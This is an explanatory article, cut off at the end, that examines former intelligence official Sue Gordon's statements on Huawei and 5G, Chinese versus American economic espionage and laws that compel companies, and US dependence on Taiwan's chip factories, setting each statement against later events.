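# Sue Gordon on technology competition with China and supply-chain security

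## Who is Sue Gordon, and what did she warn about in office?

Susan M. "Sue" Gordon is a former American intelligence officer. From August 2017 to August 2019 she was Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence, the second-ranking official in the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. In that role and since, she has argued that China competes with the United States through technology and commerce, and that some of the danger comes from products Americans and their allies buy, such as phone network equipment, business software, and chips they cannot make at home. Protecting against this kind of harm is called supply-chain security.

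Gordon joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1980 and rose to senior posts in all four of its directorates, according to DTEX's *Sue Gordon*, a profile on a security company's website. In 1998 she designed In-Q-Tel, a private non-profit through which the CIA invests in young technology firms. In 2015 she became deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, according to CSET's *Sue Gordon*, a biography from a Georgetown University research center. She was sworn in as principal deputy director of national intelligence on 7 August 2017. Two years later Dan Coats, President Trump's first director of national intelligence, resigned. By law Gordon should have become acting director, but the White House indicated that it wanted someone else. She resigned effective 15 August 2019, telling the president in a note that she did so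 "as an act of respect and patriotism, not preference".

She now sits on the boards of CACI, a technology contractor to the intelligence agencies; BlackSky, which sells satellite imagery; and SecurityScorecard, which rates the cyber defenses of companies and their suppliers. MITRE's *Susan Gordon* lists her as vice chair of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the federal government, and mentions consulting work for Microsoft. In 2023 she was also a member of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on new technology, according to The Cipher Brief's *Exclusive Interview Tracking the U.S. National Intelligence Strategy*. Some of these bodies sell, or advise the government on, things she recommends, such as wider official use of commercial technology and better security at private firms. Her statements in office predate all of these posts, but her later statements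 do not, which is relevant when reading them but doesn't prove a motive.

### Three kinds of supply-chain problem

Discussions of supply-chain security often group together problems that have little in common. One is untrusted equipment, meaning hardware or software from a company that a foreign government could force to help it spy or disrupt. The usual example is Huawei, the Chinese company that leads the world market in telecom network equipment, and the obvious remedy is to buy from someone else.

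That remedy does nothing about software that has been tampered with before an honest seller ships it. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update that an American firm then sent to thousands of customers. Dependence on a foreign maker carries a different risk. A war or blockade could stop Taiwan's chips from arriving, even though few people suspect that the chips are used for spying. John Ratcliffe, then the nominee to lead the CIA, told senators that 95 percent of advanced semiconductors are in Taiwan, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

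The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a branch of the office Gordon helped to run, listed both software supply-chain operations and technology companies with links to their governments as emerging threats in its 2018 report, *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace*. In her own public remarks from those years, though, Gordon focused on untrusted equipment.

### China in her statements of 2017 and 2018

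Chinese technology hardly came up when the Senate considered Gordon's nomination in July 2017. In *Statement for the Record*, Gordon (2017) named China once, in a list with North Korea, Russia and Iran. Her written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Ms. Susan Gordon* (2017) included one sentence about China alone, on territorial claims in the East and South China Seas, relations with Taiwan and economic engagement across East Asia. When the committee asked about cyber threats that come through the supply chain, she explained which agencies collect intelligence and which pass it to companies, and named no country.

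No senator asked her about China at the hearing either, judging by the transcript in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2017). She did volunteer that data, once scarce in intelligence, was now abundant, and that the agencies would need artificial intelligence and automation to turn noise into signal. She returned to this point in 2019 with rivals in mind.

Over the next year her remarks on China became more specific, but they were mostly about space. In April 2018, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sue Gordon on Speaking Truth to Power, Including the President* (2018), she told a conference that China had 250 satellites in orbit, up from 10 in 2000, and that it had launched more in 2017 than the United States and Russia. (The second claim doesn't match public launch counts, which show that the United States made the most launches in 2017 and China took the lead a year later.)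 Trajectory Magazine's *Building to Scale and “Creating Anew”* reports that her keynote at that year's GEOINT symposium, the satellite-intelligence industry's main conference, covered China's nuclear arsenal and its reconnaissance from orbit. The article mentions no remarks on telecoms.

In The Cipher Brief's interview *Intelligence at the Highest Levels*, from about October 2018, Gordon said China was offering real investment around the world, but that it came with security consequences "that are not obvious when you just think short term". Asked for an example, she named the telecommunications market. She also described Chinese students who train at American universities, join startups and take what they have learned home, and stressed that they did this "not illegally".

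### 5G and the case against Huawei

5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks, which carriers began to switch on in 2019. A mobile network has a core, which identifies users and routes their traffic, and towers, which exchange signals with phones. In earlier generations, a cautious government could let a supplier it distrusted build towers but keep it out of the core. 5G towers do much more of the computing. Breaking Defense's *Esper Exhorts Allies to Ban Chinese 5G* (2019) explained that this blurs the division between core and tower, so a promise to confine Huawei to "non-core" parts offers less protection than it seems to. Officials also expected driverless cars, medical devices and critical infrastructure to run over 5G networks, which would make outages far more dangerous.

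Gordon made her fullest case against Huawei in The Cipher Brief's *5 Questions for PDDNI Susan Gordon*, a set of answers from her last months in office. She started from the premise that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to act for it; a 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work. Chinese suppliers were offering whole 5G packages at prices that undercut their competitors. If enough countries accepted, Chinese firms would provide the "data backbone" of entire nations, and the Chinese government could then demand access to whatever crossed it, without a secret technical break-in. She called such firms "state-owned". Huawei rejects that label and says its employees own it, but her argument depends only on Beijing's power to compel the company. She also granted that Huawei's products offered "real capability", and she thought the problem was hard partly because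 customers had good reasons to buy them.

American officials had long worried about back doors, hidden ways into equipment that would let China eavesdrop. Harrell told the Senate in May 2019 that official pressure had led the carrier Sprint to shut out Huawei and another Chinese maker, ZTE, as early as 2010. But according to Fortune (2019), the British, who had examined Huawei's products in a special laboratory for most of a decade, reported in March 2019 that the equipment was full of security flaws. They attributed the flaws to poor engineering and had no reason to blame the Chinese state. Huawei denied being under state control.

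The British finding gives each side only limited support. Sloppy code leaves openings for any skilled intruder and would make a deliberate back door hard to tell from a mistake. But Gordon worried about what Beijing might order in the future, which inspecting today's equipment cannot reveal.

### The "dirty network" speech

On 28 March 2019, Gordon gave the keynote at a symposium of the Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas at Austin. She said that in a 5G world the United States would have to find a way to manage risk in a network "that includes technology that we can't trust". She also said, more bluntly, "You have to presume a dirty network."

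The Washington Post built a story on these remarks, and other papers carried it, including the South China Morning Post, which titled it *US braces for future 5G world largely built with mobile network gear*. According to the story, officials were still urging other countries to block Huawei but knew that many already used its cheap equipment and would keep using it. The officials had begun to look at encryption, segmented networks and stronger technical standards. Encryption scrambles traffic so that whoever controls the equipment cannot read it. Segmentation separates parts of a network so that one bad component can reach less of the rest. Neither prevents a supplier from sabotaging or shutting down its own equipment, so a network protected in these ways is still at more risk than one without the suspect parts.

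Gordon's remarks came at an awkward time. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had toured Europe in February to warn about Huawei. By 2 April only Australia among the closest intelligence allies had committed to a ban, Telecoms Tech News (2019) reported, and European carriers were assessing how a ban would affect them. The head of the British carrier Three said that changing suppliers would set it back 12 to 18 months. The press round-up in the Clements Center's *Highlights and Media Coverage of the 2019 ISP Symposium* (2019) shows that Forbes asked in a headline whether the United States had just conceded defeat to Huawei, and introduced Gordon's words with the verb "conceded". A month later Rob Strayer, a senior US official, took a line that sounded quite different, which IT Security Guru's *Huawei* (2019) summed up as "no safe level" of involvement with the company. Strayer warned that Washington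 would reconsider sharing intelligence with countries that let Huawei into their 5G networks.

The Forbes reading has some merit. If the United States could manage the risk of Huawei equipment in other countries' networks, an ally could ask why it should not manage the risk in its own, which was roughly the British position at the time. But the United States could plan for other countries to buy the equipment without approving of their decision. Ellen Nakashima, who wrote the Post's story, thought the speech reflected the "twin pressures" on officials who were asking allies to put long-term security ahead of short-term savings. The Intelligence Studies Project quoted her words with evident satisfaction.

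Gordon clarified in her answers to The Cipher Brief that she would always advocate clean networks but was "enough of a realist" to know that they would not always be possible. She reasoned that remote and poor areas have little money and few suppliers to choose from, and that a 5G world contains too many devices for anyone to vouch for them all. The first reason also applied inside the United States. CNAS (2019), in the same Senate testimony, cited an estimate that a quarter of the members of a rural carriers' association used at least some Chinese equipment. Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research, took a similar view to Gordon's that August. Williams (2019), in *Pentagon sets up new 5G shop*, quoted him on the need for "trusted communications in untrusted networks", because nobody could ever certify perfect hardware. Gordon and Strayer did not strictly contradict each other, since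 Huawei equipment could be unsafe in any amount, as he said, and still be present in some networks, as she expected.

She made a related argument during the same visit, on the LBJ School of Public Affairs' *Policy on Purpose* podcast. She said that in the Second World War, the government made the big decisions and companies supported it. Now America's strength lay in its companies, and its adversaries had noticed, which made those companies the "threat surface", the part of the country open to attack. She suggested, more as a theory than a rule, that perhaps the private sector should lead and the government support it.

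### The June 2019 speech

Washington's policy hardened between her two speeches. On 15 May 2019 Trump signed an executive order that let the government bar foreign telecom equipment it judged dangerous from American networks. The Commerce Department separately put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to a company. In *Responses to Questions for the Record*, Krebs, then a senior homeland security official, distinguished the order, which concerns what Americans buy, from the Entity List, which concerns what they sell.

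Breaking Defense's *IoT, AI Mean More Targets for US Adversaries, says Gordon* gives the fuller account of Gordon's talk at the Defense One Tech Summit in Washington on 27 June. She said that whoever can "command that data first" will have the real advantage. This applied her 2017 point about abundance to competition. When everyone has access to data and technology, the advantage goes to whoever can use them sooner. The same trend creates weaknesses, because each connected device gives attackers another way in, and each decision handed to a machine increases the damage they can do by corrupting what the machine relies on. She said 90 percent of the targets were outside government, and told companies that they too were responsible for national security. The article gives no basis for the 90 percent figure, which is probably best read as "nearly all".

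Gordon worried that China might spread disinformation through networks Huawei had built, in addition to the familiar concern about stolen information. This is the weakest of her claims, though it seems a natural extension of that concern to many readers.

Most disinformation spreads through apps and websites, which work the same way on anyone's equipment. A government can therefore spread a false story without supplying the equipment, though a hostile supplier might block or delay traffic or alter unencrypted messages.

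Her practical advice followed from the Austin speech. "End-to-end [encryption] has to be part of our daily lives," she said, according to GovCIO's *Data, Critical Infrastructure at Core of National Security Focus*. Such encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so it matters less who made the equipment in between. This was notable advice from a senior official, given that within a month Attorney General William Barr was pressing technology companies to give investigators a way into encrypted messages. Asked to grade the government's protection of its infrastructure, Gordon gave it a B "when we know it's critical infrastructure", and said it was harder to recognize what was critical. Voting systems, for instance, were seen as critical only after the 2016 election.

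She also called for more money for fundamental research at universities, without which the country risked losing its technological edge in the long run. In her 2017 written answers, she had asked more narrowly for investment in the intelligence agencies' own research, especially classified basic science.

### What the allies decided

Within days of the June speech, the Trump administration softened its position and announced plans to let US companies sell to Huawei again. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *News and Commentary* reported a complaint by the group's director, Laura Rosenberger, that such inconsistency made allies harder to persuade.

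Britain nonetheless changed its position. In April 2019 Theresa May's cabinet had leaned toward limited access for Huawei, but in July 2020 Boris Johnson's government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and told carriers to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was a new round of American sanctions, after warnings about espionage had failed to bring about a ban. The sanctions cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology and left British experts unable to vouch for whatever it would use instead. Canada announced a ban in 2022. Germany settled on a slower schedule in 2024, under which carriers would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and from the software that manages the towers by the end of 2029. The European Union had relied since 2020 on recommendations that its members followed unevenly,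 and in January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules to phase out high-risk suppliers.

Gordon's Austin speech was wrong about several close allies if it is read as a forecast that they would simply keep Huawei. But these timetables leave mixed networks in place for years after the decision to end them. Gordon was also speaking about the world, not only allies, and there the evidence supports her better. ITIF (2025), a report from a Washington technology think tank, found that Huawei had increased its share of the global telecom-equipment market despite the American restrictions.

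Removing Huawei equipment did not make a network secure either. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the largest American carriers, which federal rules had long discouraged from using Huawei equipment.

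## How does she say Chinese theft differs from ordinary spying?

After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in mid-May 2026, President Trump spoke to Sean Hannity of Fox News about protecting American companies from theft. "We do things, and they do things, and that's the way it is," he said. He said he would like to see it "taken care of", but that China had been doing it for 50 years. Gordon disagreed in an interview with Nicolle Wallace on the news channel MS NOW. Raw Story's *'Like we've changed sides'* (2026) quotes the interview at length.

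She granted that spying is "a really old profession" and that nations have found it useful. But she said the United States keeps a "bright line" between its government and its private sector, and does not break into Chinese companies to take their designs. Chinese law obliges every citizen and company to hand over information on request, including other people's data that they handle. She called this "probably the most concrete difference". She therefore rejected the idea that the two countries do the same thing, and thought the president's remark made allies feel "like we've changed sides".

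Gordon was distinguishing economic espionage, the theft of company secrets to benefit a country's own firms, from spying on governments. American officials have long insisted on this distinction. In 2015, after Chinese hackers took the personnel files of millions of federal employees, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that one had to "kind of salute" them, since his own agencies would have done the same. China accepted the distinction on paper that September, when Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage.

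### Does the United States spy on companies?

Taken literally, her claim that "we don't go trooping into Chinese companies" is hard to reconcile with the National Security Agency's (NSA) reported break-in at Huawei. In March 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. The agency wanted to learn whether Huawei worked for the Chinese military and to find ways into the equipment Huawei sold abroad, so that it could spy on the people using it. Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had obtained the source code of some Huawei products, which is intellectual property. A White House spokeswoman replied that the United States does not give the intelligence it collects to American companies to make them more competitive.

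Her reply matches the written rule better than Gordon's version does. A presidential directive of 2014 and an executive order of 2022 forbid collecting foreign trade secrets to give American firms a commercial advantage, but allow collecting them to protect national security. Under that rule, the NSA may read Huawei's source code to find a way into a network, but may not pass the code to Huawei's American competitors. Whether the spying is allowed therefore depends on its purpose, and a company can be a legitimate target. Because the rule rests on presidential orders, a later president can rewrite it without Congress.

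Wallace asked whether the line still held in Trump's second term. Gordon said she had not seen the laws go away, but acknowledged that some people might be acting differently without anyone having found out.

She had reason to hedge. A year earlier Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, had said that the agency's top priority was China, and in particular helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage", according to Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025). On 8 September 2026 he told a conference in Washington that the CIA needed different intelligence targets because the private sector now holds much of the relevant information, MeriTalk reported. *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, said that Ellis counted Chinese firms in artificial intelligence, semiconductors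 and biotechnology as legitimate targets. According to Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), the New York Times called his comments "rare" because American officials had traditionally been less open about such work. This suggests that the CIA may have been doing such work before its officials spoke openly about it.

China's commerce ministry answered that Washington was ignoring its own limits. Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026) cites both the 2014 directive and the 2022 order. Ellis's reported remarks don't fully support the accusation. Spying on a chip company does not break the rule if the aim is to inform the government, and in the same speech Ellis defined success as giving "the president and other policymakers" an intelligence advantage, according to AFCEA's *CIA Deputy Director*. His earlier remark about helping American companies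 is more problematic because it could mean warning them about Chinese spies, which the rule allows, or telling them what their competitors are building, which it does not.

### What Chinese law requires

China's National Intelligence Law took effect on 28 June 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation used in Tanner 2017, *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*). Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand this help. Gordon's paraphrase was more specific than these two articles, which don't mention data, although Article 16 lets officers inspect files (National People's Congress 2017, *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*).

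Legal scholars disagree about how far the duty reaches. Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security law, thought the law shifted people's obligations from "defense" to "offense". A 2014 law had required them to help stop foreign spies, but this one could require them to help China's own spies. He noted that the law doesn't define "intelligence" or give anyone an explicit right to refuse. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in the Financial Times that intelligence work under the law must be defensive, and that Article 7 does not authorize pre-emptive spying. Article 11 gives Gu some support, since it describes the information to be collected as concerning foreign-backed conduct that endangers China. But Article 2 extends intelligence work to economic development and "other important national interests", which could include almost anything.

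Lawyers have also disagreed about whether the law applies abroad. A Chinese law firm advised Huawei in 2018 that its foreign subsidiaries and their staff were outside the law's territorial scope. A Swedish law firm concluded the next year that the law could cover such subsidiaries, though it worked from an English translation and did not interpret the text as a Chinese court would.

The law sets no penalty for failing to cooperate, though Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work. Jeremy Daum, who translates and analyzes Chinese legislation, thinks a plain refusal would probably not count as obstruction. Clarke (2026), in *No, New York Times*, is less sure. Both think the question matters little in practice, because the Chinese state can threaten people without any legal basis and the courts offer no protection. For the same reason, the "strict approval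 procedures" for official access to company data may also matter little, though DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* identified them as a possible limit on Article 14.

Gordon's conclusion therefore seems sound in practice, although the 2017 law supports it less strongly than she implied. A better example is a set of rules, in force since 2021, that gives companies a specific duty to report newly found software flaws to the state within two days. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* describes these rules as a source of material for Chinese hackers.

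People can easily infer too much from a general duty like this. In early December 2026 John Ratcliffe, by then CIA director, said that any Chinese national is required to share information with Chinese intelligence. The New York Times reported this as confirmation that a woman under suspicion in a controversy over the chip company Nvidia had ties to Chinese intelligence. Clarke objected that by this reasoning Ratcliffe had confirmed the same about every Chinese citizen. The NCSC, the counterintelligence branch of Gordon's old office, was more careful, warning that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist (NCSC 2023).

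The duty to cooperate also has less to do with theft than Gordon suggested. A government hacker can break into an American company from an office in China without the cooperation that Article 7 requires. The duty does matter a good deal for her case against Huawei, which depends on what Beijing could order a supplier to do.

### American powers to compel companies

The United States also compels companies to hand over data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government order American phone and internet companies to turn over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court reviews the general procedures, usually once a year, but does not approve each target. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American investigators can demand data that a provider controls even if the data are stored in another country. A European official who is told to avoid Huawei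 because Beijing can compel it might fairly raise the same concern about American cloud providers.

American officials usually answer that courts supervise these powers and companies can challenge them. Tanner makes this contrast, citing the many lawsuits that corporations and foundations have filed in American courts against intelligence requests. Yahoo challenged orders under the predecessor of Section 702 in 2007 and lost, but it did get a hearing before judges who could have ruled for it. Section 702 also expires unless Congress renews it, while China's law has no expiry date. Frudd (2026) reports in *Takeaways from DNI nominee's confirmation hearing* that in June 2026 an extension of the surveillance act was caught up in a dispute between Trump and the Democrats over the acting intelligence chief.

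This answer is more persuasive to Americans than to foreigners. In 2020 the European Union's highest court found that American surveillance law gave Europeans no adequate way to seek redress. The 2022 executive order that repeated the ban on commercial spying was largely an attempt to satisfy that court.

Much of what Gordon told Wallace needs qualifying, since both governments spy on foreign companies and can force their own companies to help. But two differences remain. First, companies in the United States can contest a demand before independent judges. Second, there is no public evidence that American agencies hand stolen Chinese designs to American firms, while there is considerable evidence on the Chinese side. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel for the benefit of Chinese competitors, though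 none has stood trial. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes employees at General Electric, Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical who tried to steal trade secrets for Chinese entities. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage over thousands of pages of confidential AI material. Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’* recounts the case.

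Her remark about allies is harder to test. She gave no example of an ally who had reacted this way to Trump's words, and many allied governments had known since the Snowden leaks that the United States spied on them and on some of their companies. But American officials had spent years asking those governments to pay more for equipment, arguing that Beijing behaves differently, and that request is harder to justify when the president plays down the difference.

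### Salt Typhoon

The Salt Typhoon break-ins at American carriers, the most damaging Chinese operation revealed since Gordon left office, were ordinary spying by her distinction. An American agency would be glad to have the same access to Chinese leaders. According to AFCEA, the hackers are linked to China's Ministry of State Security and have been active since at least 2019. They entered through routers and the systems that carriers use to manage their networks, and obtained records of whom particular people communicated with, when and where, and in some cases the contents of calls and texts. CSIS reports that they also reached systems used for police wiretaps and singled out individuals including Trump and JD Vance, who were then candidates.

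The operation is better evidence of how much China can collect. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* says officials will almost certainly never know its full extent. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the United States still could not say with confidence the hackers were gone, and in September Ellis said, "The risk is still high."

A separate Chinese campaign, Volt Typhoon, fits neither of Gordon's categories. Its operators got into American military installations overseas and, according to CSIS, showed they could sabotage them. Preparing for wartime sabotage is different from spying or copying designs, and "they do things" describes all three poorly.

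### The 2026 hearings

Two congressional hearings in the summer of 2026 again examined the theft of commercial technology, whose main targets now include AI companies. On 25 June David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that Beijing combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In written testimony Shedd called industrial espionage "a key variable" behind China's economic rise and military buildup. He also alleged that the Chinese military gets first use of stolen commercial secrets.

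Some of what worried him is legal. Domino Theory quotes him asking how the FBI should treat a partly Chinese-owned firm that makes a lawful bid for a startup working on self-driving cars. Gordon had made a similar point in 2018 about Chinese students who took their knowledge home "not illegally". A policy against theft would not stop either the bid or the students.

John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, urged the same committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Magnier reported that Yang and some lawmakers agreed Beijing's campaigns needed to be curbed, but thought broad measures against students, researchers and property owners of Chinese descent would make the country less secure. The Justice Department had already run into this problem with its China Initiative, a program of prosecutions begun in 2018. It ended the program in 2022, after several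 cases against academics had collapsed and critics had accused it of bias. Gordon's phrase about "every Chinese citizen" described a legal duty, but it is easy to hear as an accusation, and officials who treated it as one would investigate many innocent people.

On 21 July the House Intelligence Committee heard from a second group of witnesses. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's spies would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser in his first term, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because fighting terrorism had drawn resources away. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the targets now included many more private companies.

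Distillation, a newer practice, is harder to classify. A developer sends large numbers of questions to someone else's AI model and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, the day Ellis spoke in Washington, the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese developers of covertly distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. If the American account is right, the companies took something commercially valuable without permission. But a government can be aware of copying without directing it, and a firm that copies a competitor for its own profit has not necessarily spied for its government.

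### Influence, interference and proof

On 16 July, between the two hearings, Trump gave a speech about what he described as newly revealed intelligence on China and the 2020 election. The next day, Gordon told PBS News Hour in *Former intelligence official on Trump's election allegations* (2026) that nothing made public had changed the conclusion that the 2020 election was sound. She distinguished influence, which shapes what voters believe, from interference, which physically changes votes. She considered Chinese influence real, aggressive and hard to counter, but said the chance of interference large enough to matter was "vanishingly small" because Americans run their elections locally.

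The intelligence agencies had made much the same distinction in an assessment published in March 2021. They found no sign that any foreign actor had tried to alter voter registrations, ballots or vote counts in the 2020 election. Most of them also judged that China had considered trying to influence the result but decided against it, though the senior intelligence officer for cyber issues dissented in part.

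Gordon also said that "intelligence is simply intent" and that it is "a long way" from knowing what China means to do to showing an activity, an impact and an outcome. Her description of intelligence is too strong, because intelligence can also record what a rival has done, as it did with Salt Typhoon, but she is right about the gap between intent and outcome. She counted gathering information about voters as a form of influence. If Beijing holds files on American voters, that is evidence that it wanted to know about them and perhaps to persuade them. Showing that it changed a vote would require different evidence, such as altered registration records or paper ballots that do not match the machine count. Her assurance is also stronger for votes, which officials can recount, than for opinions, because nobody can say exactly how an outside campaign affected them.

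A conviction like Ding's proves that someone took the files, but not that a Chinese company built anything better or sooner because of them. Supporting Shedd's claim about China's rise would require tracing stolen designs into particular products and separating their effect from that of China's own research, subsidies and lawful purchases.

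## Why does she see Taiwan's chip factories as an American weakness?

American companies such as Nvidia, Apple and AMD design many of the world's best processors, but they rely mostly on factories in Taiwan to make them. Taiwan is about 100 miles off the Chinese coast, and Beijing claims it as its territory. Gordon worried that the United States could lose this supply, and she thought the country was partly to blame because it had neglected its own factories.

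### How chip design and manufacture came apart

Most chip companies used to manufacture what they designed, as Intel and Samsung still do. TSMC, founded in Taiwan in 1987, was a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. CSIS's *Taiwan’s Semiconductor Dominance* describes how this let American firms give up their factories, or "fabs", and invest in research and design. Both sides benefited, because a modern fab costs well over $10 billion, and a foundry can spread that cost over many customers and learn from all of their orders. But the American share of world chipmaking fell from roughly 40 percent in 1990 to around 12 percent in 2020.

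By December 2020 Taiwan and South Korea had all of the world's capacity to mass-produce chips below 7 nanometers, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors*. (These figures are names for generations of manufacturing, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and no longer measure any particular part of the chip.)

### What she said in 2020

Gordon gave her views in an interview with The Cipher Brief, *Taiwan's Critical Impact on the U.S. Supply Chain*. The interview is undated, but another in the same series, *How Taiwan's Manufacturing of Semiconductors Impacts the World*, ran during the presidential vote count, which places hers in early November 2020.

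Gordon said the United States and China had both "under-invested" in manufacturing and were "hugely dependent" on Taiwan, which would be "incredibly important over the next five years". If the supply failed, she said, "we would struggle in the short term". In the longer term, if the United States built factories to match its strength in design, Taiwan would supply commodity products that were "important, but not critical". Otherwise, the vulnerability would get worse. She expected China to work on its own dependence too. Asked what could disrupt the industry, she named a serious conflict in the region and American decisions that took the country's technological lead for granted.

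James Lewis, a technology specialist at the think tank CSIS, told The Cipher Brief that for the United States "Taiwan could be replaced". He pointed to America's laboratories, research spending and global market share. He also thought Taiwan's chips were critical to some companies' business models but not to the military.

Lewis's measures suggest the United States could rebuild a chip industry, but they give little indication of how long this would take or what would happen in the meantime, which was Gordon's concern. His military point has some merit, since many weapons run on older chips. But as late as 2024, only TSMC and Samsung could reliably mass-produce the advanced chips used in F-35 fighters and new AI systems, according to Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024). Later research has mostly supported Gordon. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence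 and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concluded that, without earlier investment in other factories, there were "generally no good options" if China moved to absorb Taiwan, even peacefully. *Silicon Island*, from Lewis's own institution, CSIS, found Taiwan's companies "inextricably embedded" in industries that the American economy depends on.

### Arizona after five years

Gordon's five years ended in November 2025. She was right that the United States would decide to build. When she spoke, TSMC had announced a single $12 billion plant in Arizona. Congress then set aside $52 billion for the industry in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown to $265 billion. (President Trump put it at $365 billion when the company broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, and TSMC corrected him.)

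But the factories are taking longer than her five-year horizon might suggest. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the current schedule. The first fab has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, and Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it this year, though Apple hasn't said what share of its supply that is. The second should start volume production of 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027, almost five years after TSMC began making them in Taiwan. The third, for 2-nanometer chips and a newer process, is due by the end of the decade. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first fab is adding to TSMC's profits. High American costs had put that in doubt.

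After the silicon is made, advanced AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and fast memory closely together. In June 2026 David Feith, a former technology official at the National Security Council, told a forum in Taipei that wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, still had to go from Arizona to Taiwan for this step. He dismissed rumors that the United States would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. TSMC began early construction of a packaging plant in Arizona only this year. If China blockaded Taiwan now, some of the most valuable chips made in Arizona could not be finished.

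Taiwan has not become a commodity supplier either. More than four years after Gordon's interview, Ratcliffe estimated that it has nearly all advanced semiconductors. TSMC introduces its newest processes in Taiwan and brings them to Arizona years later, so for now its American plants make the older generation. Intel provides an alternative, since it began making its own most advanced processors in Arizona in late 2025, but most American chip designers still depend on TSMC. Gordon's forecast was conditional, and she never said the work would be finished in five years. A generous reading is that she was right about the decision but too optimistic about how soon it would matter.

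### Why divergence makes China harder to read

Gordon also argued that if both countries succeeded, each would have "more insular design and manufacturing approaches", and their capabilities would diverge. While Chinese and American companies use the same foundries and tools, an analyst in Washington can judge a Chinese product fairly well by asking how an American firm would have built it. Once the companies stop sharing suppliers, that habit becomes what intelligence officers call mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that a rival thinks and builds as one's own side does.

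She thought Americans "might not be thinking about" this part of China's push for independence. In her view, a more isolated China would be "poised to have peer-level capabilities" because it had combined its own investment with what it took by spying and theft. The United States would then have to spend money to avoid losing touch with those capabilities. Lewis also expected the industries to split, but he thought this would keep China "in second place for a long time".

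She attributes divergence to what each country chooses to invest in, leaving out American export controls, which have probably mattered at least as much. The sanctions on Huawei's chip supply were already in force when she spoke. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rules covered sales by many foreign companies and barred Americans from helping Chinese firms produce such chips. Washington has since wavered. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Such sales tend to slow divergence, because Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips keep using American software and methods. The sales also give China more of the computing power that the controls were meant to deny it. Beijing has meanwhile discouraged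 its companies from relying on Nvidia.

The controls held China back but did not stop it. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer chip that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made without the most advanced Dutch lithography machines. Huawei has also compensated for its weaker AI chips by wiring many of them together. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that one such 384-processor system had nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's leading 72-processor system, while using about four times the electricity. This is close to what Gordon had in mind. An analyst would have underestimated Huawei by comparing the two companies chip by chip, and might not have looked for the system at all if they assumed that nobody would accept such a power bill.

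### The DeepSeek surprise

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released two AI models in December 2024 and January 2025 that came close to the best American ones, apparently at far lower cost. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay from early 2025 that does not mention Gordon's interview.

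The episode seems at first to fit her warning well. American companies were spending enormous sums on computing power, and many people assumed a competitor would have to do the same. DeepSeek had less access to good chips, so it had more reason to economize.

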